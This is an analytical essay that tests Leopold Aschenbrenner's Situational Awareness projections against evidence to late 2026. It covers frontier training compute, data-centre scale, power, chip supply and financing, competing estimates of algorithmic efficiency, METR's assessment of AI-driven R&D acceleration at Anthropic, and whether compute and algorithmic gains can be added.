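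OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it at least as useful to triple post-training as to triple pretraining. If a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling the first adds $400 million and tripling the second adds $4 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a lab reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which in this example would cut the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

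OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training GPT-5 until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and materials. Reinforcement learning needs many good practice tasks, which take time to design, and a lot of testing to find out what works. Both are slower and more expensive with a bigger model, because the model has to attempt the tasks over and over. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and You believes OpenAI considered even GPT-4.5 worse at it than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

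This kind of saving can't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining in eight months, and tripling it from there doubles the total compute of the run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

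### Most of the hardware does other work

OpenAI's total computing capacity kept growing even though GPT-5 had a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 0.6 OOMs a year. The training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew by less than 0.2 OOMs a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which on its own would suggest that scaling had nearly stopped.

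Final training runs account for a small part of what a lab spends on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, basic research, training data written by models, and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

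Serving users also takes a large share of compute spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. If final training runs took the same share of research and development spending at Anthropic as at OpenAI, they would make up about 6% of Anthropic's total compute spending.

Aschenbrenner's compute count includes only the final training run. A lab could double its hardware without raising the compute total if it used all of the increase for experiments and paying customers. The experiments may still lead to better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner would count as algorithmic efficiency.

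### Clusters and spending

The cluster forecasts have held up better than the forecast of training runs, at least so far. This table compares Situational Awareness' forecast with the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks:

| Year | Forecast chips (H100 equivalents) | Largest site | Forecast power | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | 0.24 GW |
| 2026 | 1 million | about 1 million | 1 GW | 1.04 GW |
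| 2028 | 10 million | 3.7 million (planned) | 10 GW | 2.3 GW (planned) |

xAI's Colossus 1, in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Epoch AI projected that its successor, Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. That works out at 0.5 OOMs a year, exactly Aschenbrenner's rate.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Anthropic uses the site, whose computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 is second with 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost $35 billion, which also matches the tens of billions Aschenbrenner expected a 2026 cluster to cost.

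A million H100s running for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what the line requires in December 2026. But companies divide these sites among many jobs and sometimes several users. Anthropic, for example, rents part of Colossus 2. A site that opens in late 2026 also can't produce a finished model until some months later.

The labs' budgets have grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Total investment has exceeded the forecast in *Situational Awareness*,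 where Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Epoch AI expects capital spending alone to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

The 2028 forecast of a 10 GW cluster with 10 million H100 equivalents looks much too high. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin should draw the most electricity that year, at about 2.3 GW, less than a quarter of the forecast. Meta's Hyperion should have the most computing power, at 3.7 million H100 equivalents, which is 0.4 OOMs short. Epoch AI counts a site only once construction has started, so developers could still add to these plans, but a 10 GW site by 2028 would be a big surprise. A lab that wanted 10 million H100 equivalents for one run would have to link several sites.

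### Training runs can't keep getting longer

Epoch AI found that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Waiting has a cost, because chips and algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to settle on its chips and methods when training starts. If it starts L years before the deadline, the run lasts L years, but the technology is L years out of date when it ends. With technology improving at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

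L × e^(−gL)

Starting a training run earlier helps at first, but hurts once its hardware and algorithms are too old. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous annual growth rate of hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Multiplying these gives 4.05, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

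If training times keep growing, leading models will reach the limit on useful training time around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). The limit depends on how fast algorithms improve. A run could usefully last a year if they improve twofold a year, but less than six months if they improve sixfold.

After that, growth in training compute would have to come from more and better chips. Without longer runs, growth of 0.7 OOMs a year would drop to roughly 0.5, which is still enough to keep up with Aschenbrenner's line. But if the recent pace is closer to the 0.6 OOMs a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, growth would drop to between 0.4 and 0.45. Developers could make up the difference by expanding their clusters faster.

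### Power, chips and money

Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint, but he thought the United States could overcome it with natural gas. By his calculation, a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in under a year. Building the power stations would be harder and cost around $100 billion. Developers have already used gas to avoid waiting for slow grid connections. xAI apparently powered its Colossus cluster mainly with mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4.

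Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collects several studies that suggest power is less of an obstacle than many people think. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. One study describes a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though according to the study, developers would probably build sites of several gigawatts first. But all the AI data centres in the world had a combined capacity of only about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster for 2030 would alone need more than three times that.

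The supply of chips may matter more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or 0.4 OOMs. Labs have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

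Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Continued fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In You's view, that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. A lab could also put a larger share of its compute into its biggest training run. Going from 10% of its research budget to 30% would add half an OOM, but it would leave less compute for experiments, and the lab could do this only once.

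The evidence on whether money will limit growth is mixed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a 1 GW data centre at $38 billion. At that price, Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster would cost $380 billion and his 100 GW cluster $3.8 trillion, though better chips would deliver more computing per gigawatt. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash coming in from their businesses in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on savings and borrowing. Two months later, a case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. Investors will probably keep funding expansion while revenue grows that fast, but it may not continue to do so.

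### How far could compute grow by 2031?

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That growth would lead to a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly above Aschenbrenner's projection of 1.7 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* later found that a national project could reach that scale by the end of 2027 if the United States pooled its computing resources. The project would cost a smaller share of national income each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. This shows that a government could fund such a run and that the supply of chips and factories wouldn't rule it out, but it is weak evidence of what competing companies will do.

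The arithmetic behind the Mythos estimate gives a more modest picture for a single company. Suppose a leading lab has about 10 GW of hardware at the end of 2027, 17 GW at the end of 2028, 28 GW a year later and 40 GW at the end of 2030. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. Suppose also that the lab gives between a quarter and a third of its hardware to its largest run for three months, at 40% of peak speed, using 8-bit arithmetic:

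| Year of model | Power for the run | Compute (FLOP) | Line in mid-year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

On these assumptions, the largest runs stay above the line until 2030 and then fall below it. Growth from 2029 to 2031 is only about 0.2 OOMs a year. The figures for power and for the speed of chips that Nvidia hasn't yet released are guesses. The assumed share of hardware is more plausible, because three months on 30% of a lab's chips uses about 7% of a year's capacity, close to the 6% estimated for Anthropic from the spending figures.

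Data could limit the value of these runs even if labs can afford them. Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and such models need more training data per active parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so if the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter, the 2031 run would use 12 trillion active parameters and about 3,000 trillion tokens. If labs can gather 200 trillion different tokens, including images and video, they will have about a fifteenth of what they need. They could train on the data about four times and make the model about four times as large as would otherwise be ideal. Repetition keeps helping until about 16 passes, but each tenfold increase in compute would then improve the model by less than before.

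Companies may also choose to slow down. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). At a growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, a six-week delay puts a company's training compute about 0.06 OOMs below trend, and a year's delay would put it half an OOM below. The largest training runs across the industry would slow only if other companies delayed too.

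## Has algorithmic efficiency improved as projected, and can it keep improving?

Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithmic efficiency, 0.5 OOMs (about a factor of 3) a year, is much harder to check than his rate for compute. Published estimates of the actual rate range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60 a year. If those rates had held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026, the total gain would be less than 1 OOM at the lowest estimate and more than 6 at the highest. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The estimates closest to Aschenbrenner's own definition fit his projection fairly well, but there is less reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

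### What the standard estimate measured

The projection leans heavily on Ho and colleagues, who gathered results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they recorded the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the publication date and the loss on one of three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both count for more as time passes:

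effective parameters = N × e^(at)

effective data = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. The paper's central coefficients give a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.90, so the yearly factor is e^0.96, or about 2.6. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 8.7 months, close to the paper's reported median of 8.4 months.

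The estimate of the total is more reliable than the estimate of either part. Neither a nor b is clearly different from zero by itself, because a fit that raises one lowers the other. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model, and the ten that best predicted held-out results gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also looked for later models that matched older ones, such as GPT-2, with less compute. This more direct method gave halving times of 6 to 15 months.

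The study covers only pretraining, which fits Aschenbrenner's accounting, since he counts most gains made after pretraining as unhobbling. A bigger problem is that the data end in 2023 and come from models whose developers published the details, so they exclude methods that leading labs have kept secret. Labs also tended to adopt better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered the loss.

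### Later estimates

Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, but published no calculation behind the figure.

Aaron Scher's much higher estimates, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), are based on models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute required fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement is about 60-fold. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

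In February 2026 Anson Ho, a co-lead author of the earlier study, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Anthropic has informally estimated a 3-fold yearly gain from post-training alone, one of the few such figures, but gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying this by the 3-fold gain from pretraining gives 9, close to Ho's best guess.

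*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model and must reach a fixed loss on a fixed set of text, using eight H100s and about 124 million parameters. The contest controls for much that the other studies have to guess at, and it documents every record. Almost all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic, not from running the chips more efficiently. The total gain was about 30-fold, or 1.6 times a year over the seven years since GPT-2.

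The choice of seven years matters because the contest began only in 2024, and a thirtyfold gain over two years would be 5.5 times a year. Gundlach's longer period makes more sense if contestants were mostly applying ideas the field had built up since 2019 than if they were inventing new ones. He also estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year.

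The last column of this table shows what each rate would have added between March 2023 and December 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Total in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | small models, fixed data and size | 1.6x | 0.8 |
| Gundlach, with data | small models | 2.2x | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 1.8 |
| Aschenbrenner's projection | pretraining | 3.2x | 1.9 |
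| Amodei | not specified | 4x | 2.2 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | all training | 10x | 3.7 |
| Scher | catching up to a given score | 16x to 60x | 4.5 to 6.6 |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Catching up can be much easier than improving the best models with the same compute, partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an example from before the chatbot era, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities for about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it treats this as an efficiency gain of over 30 times. Distillation requires a larger model that already exists, so catch-up figures probably overstate the rate of progress at the frontier,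 which is the rate that matters for forecasting the first AGI.

Small samples can also produce implausible rates of improvement. By the estimates Ho used, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. That figure reflects differences between OpenAI and xAI more than it reflects a year of research.

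The statistical studies have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Ho and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has also estimated algorithmic progress, objected that labs differ, and that ignoring this could make the estimate much too high or too low. Suppose the most skilful labs also train the largest models. The fit would then attribute some of the gains from their skill to compute, and underestimate algorithmic progress. If labs with small budgets had the better methods, it would overestimate progress. Whitfill calculated that true growth could be as little as a ninth of the published rate, which would cut it from 0.45 OOMs a year to 0.05, and the gain since GPT-4 to 0.2 OOMs. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. Still, when Whitfill and two colleagues made their own estimate in 2025, they also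 got about 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

Ho still thinks a severalfold gain each year is likely, because different methods keep giving estimates of that size. One simple comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Fitting the relation between compute and MMLU scores gives a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

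### How much of the gain is better data?

If algorithmic efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have increased almost a million times between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years later. Yet the two networks are fairly similar in design. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that better data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, have models generate more of it, and pay experts to write problems and solutions in the fields they want a model to master. Surge AI, a company that supplies such material, had over $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

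Ho and colleagues can't distinguish gains from better text from gains from better ways of learning from the same text, because both have the same effect in their equations. Their central fit attributes nearly all the gain to the data side, as Millidge's argument would suggest, but small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse that result.

Gundlach is more sceptical about the gains from better data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of carefully filtered text. The original may have needed about 100 billion. Better data was not the only reason for this apparent three- to fourfold gain, because OpenAI had trained on a small dataset many times, while Karpathy used a large one once and chose a better ratio of text to parameters. Gundlach guesses that, with the amount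 of data held fixed, better quality brought a gain of 2 to 4 times over the whole period. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics, where developers can supply material very close to the questions.

A gain counts the same toward the total whether it comes from data or algorithms, but its source affects how broadly a model improves. A better optimizer should help with almost anything a model learns, whereas a million worked problems in organic chemistry mostly help with chemistry. If data supplied most of the gain, benchmark scores would rise faster than general ability, and labs would have to keep paying for new material in each field.

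### Is the algorithm term on track?

To reach Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 1.6- to 4.2-fold a year from GPT-4's release. Gundlach's figure for fixed data is at the bottom of that yearly range, and Amodei's guess is near the top. At the roughly 3-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found, algorithms would add 2.3 OOMs by the end of 2027, slightly more than Aschenbrenner's best guess of 2.

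Anson Ho's figure of 10 would add 4.8 OOMs, but it includes post-training, so putting it in the algorithm row would count some of the unhobbling gains twice. The projection for pretraining therefore looks about right, if anything slightly low. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the best statistical study stops in 2023, the cleanest experiment uses models thousands of times smaller than those of the leading labs, and no public study has measured how much those labs' pretraining methods have improved since GPT-4.

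### Why the rate might fall

Economists who study research often relate results to cumulative effort, the sum of all the work done so far. In the version that Epoch AI describes, each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. On a logarithmic scale this becomes

OOMs of efficiency gained = r × OOMs of growth in cumulative effort

Estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. If r is 1, a steady gain of 0.5 OOMs a year requires cumulative effort to triple every year. Labs managed roughly this while they were small, but they can't keep tripling their staff for long. If growth in cumulative effort falls from 0.5 OOMs a year to 0.2, algorithmic progress also falls to 0.2 OOMs a year.

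Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, because many methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Limits on chips and money would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. Small experiments by Gundlach and others suggest that some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. If so, part of the measured gain came from scaling up, and gains of that kind would slow as scaling slowed.

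Algorithmic progress showed no sign of slowing up to 2023. Ho and colleagues split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020 and found faster progress after every split, by a large margin for 2017 and a slight one for the other years. Their method was too imprecise to rule out moderate changes, and they warn that researchers may have found the easiest improvements first. In the training contest, progress has recently sped up, and Gundlach thinks efficiency could rise by several more OOMs before it levels off.

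### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The argument for a slowdown assumes that humans supply most of the research effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the best evidence so far that AI systems now supply a large part of it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

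Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

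The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

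### What a doubling would mean for algorithms

If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms have to speed up by more than a factor of two. Suppose compute adds c OOMs a year and algorithms used to add a. If total progress becomes s times as fast, the rate for algorithms rises by a factor of

s + (s − 1) × c / a

With Aschenbrenner's rates, c and a are both 0.5, so if overall progress doubles, algorithms improve three times as fast, at 1.5 OOMs a year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gets a similar factor of 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

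At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms added 1.3 OOMs between GPT-4's release and October 2025. Fourteen months at 1.5 OOMs a year would add about 1.7 more, for a total of 3.0. Anthropic would have reached the top of Aschenbrenner's range a year before his deadline. The total would be 2.2 OOMs if overall progress sped up by only 1.3 times, and 4.2 if it tripled. These figures assume that equal steps on the index correspond to equal numbers of OOMs. They also count everything except compute as algorithms, including post-training and part of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling.

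### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test the algorithm term directly, and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but cannot check METR's explanation of its cause.

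Several other explanations fit the public scores. In April, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that Anthropic might be catching up, or might have increased its training compute unusually fast for Claude Mythos, which cost users about five times as much as earlier models. METR's internal data count against the compute explanation. A one-off jump also fits poorly once the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos with no change in the trend.

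A jump and a smaller acceleration may both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points well. By the formula above, algorithmic progress would still have sped up by a factor of about 2.3.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a harder objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, since it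 found acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR's results are consistent with this explanation. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as it would if Anthropic were partly repeating what others had already done. METR suggested that the index may instead understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It still judged that AI was the main cause of the current pace, but the evidence that might rule out a late boost from reasoning models is not public.

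Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In an August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

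The doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the answer. Models are approaching full marks on benchmarks of this kind, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the length of tasks that models should be able to complete 80% of the time, based on benchmark trends. The projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

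### Can AI keep the faster pace going?

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The figure today should be higher, perhaps 10, because a year of faster progress has used up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026), in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

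*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted details of its analysis of bottlenecks. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

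AI would have to become more helpful every year just to maintain the present pace of progress, because new ideas get harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. If AI made each researcher 10 times as productive but never improved on that, total research labour would again grow only as fast as the number of researchers, and on Cotra's reasoning progress would drift back towards its old rate.

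## Can gains from compute and algorithms simply be added?

Aschenbrenner projects growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, then adds the two. This works only if neither affects the other, but there is now fair evidence that the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute a developer uses. A forecaster can also easily count the same improvement twice, once as compute and once as algorithmic efficiency.

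### What addition requires

The formula E = C × A gives a reliable forecast only if A is the same at every level of compute. A method that cuts the compute needed for a small training run by 90% must do the same for a huge one.

Suppose instead that A grows as C to the power 0.2. If a lab uses 100 times as much compute and changes nothing else, A rises by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Effective compute grows by a factor of 250, which is 2.4 OOMs, and the ledger shows 2 OOMs from compute and 0.4 from algorithms. But the lab has not developed any new algorithms, and the 0.4 would not have appeared without the extra compute.

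This happens whenever the two lines on the graph of performance against compute are not parallel. Suppose the reducible part of the loss (the part that more training can remove) falls as C^−α with the old method and as C^−β with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so

A ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, A is constant and the forecaster can add the two gains. If β is 20% larger than α (say, 0.06 instead of 0.05), A grows as C^0.2, as in the example.

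### How much of the past gain depended on scale?

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) by 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

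Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, gave a gain of less than a factor of 10 at this scale. They then added published estimates for better data, better tokenization, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token. This brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

The researchers next trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, read text one token at a time while carrying forward a running summary. In their first results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage quadrupled while compute grew 30-fold, so A grew roughly as C^0.4, twice the exponent in the example above. Extrapolating these trends to 10²³ FLOP gave a total gain of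 over 20,000-fold.

At about that scale, 91% of the gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and training text. The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. The researchers calculate that the old and new rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the new rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that the gain from Chinchilla is larger above GPT-3's scale, but his count of orders of magnitude has no way to include a multiplier that grows with scale.

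The gain from later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, hardly depends on scale. The researchers found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one built in the style of 2017, so the two lines are nearly parallel. The exponent for the LSTM was 0.067.

### Objections to the experiment

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects to how far the estimate extrapolates. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate at 10²³ is five OOMs beyond the largest run. The researchers trained LSTMs only below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so for those the gap is more than six OOMs.

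Over such a distance, a small error in slope greatly changes the total. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930, while the current revision puts it at 3,360. If the true difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is 25% larger or smaller than the measured one, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. But the same two changes supply most of the gain in every version of the calculation, so this finding is much more reliable than any of the totals.

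Ho also points out that the experiments left out post-training and relied on earlier literature for the effect of better data. This is a serious gap, because models improved a lot in 2025 even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

Other evidence mostly suggests that scale matters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects further examples in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but one later study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²²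 FLOP and another estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute.

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small models, but with enough compute it is better not to filter. In that case, a gain measured in a small experiment would overstate the benefit to a leading lab.

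Public data on finished models can't show whether gains from compute and algorithms can simply be added. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' benchmark scores, notes that it had too few starting models of sufficiently different sizes to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

### The total can be right when the split is wrong

If algorithmic efficiency (A) depends on compute (C), the measured gain from algorithms depends on the baseline, and two baselines can give different but correct results for the same models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a lab built ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design, its models would become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs. They would not improve at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming the gain from mixture-of-experts is a constant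 factor of 2.

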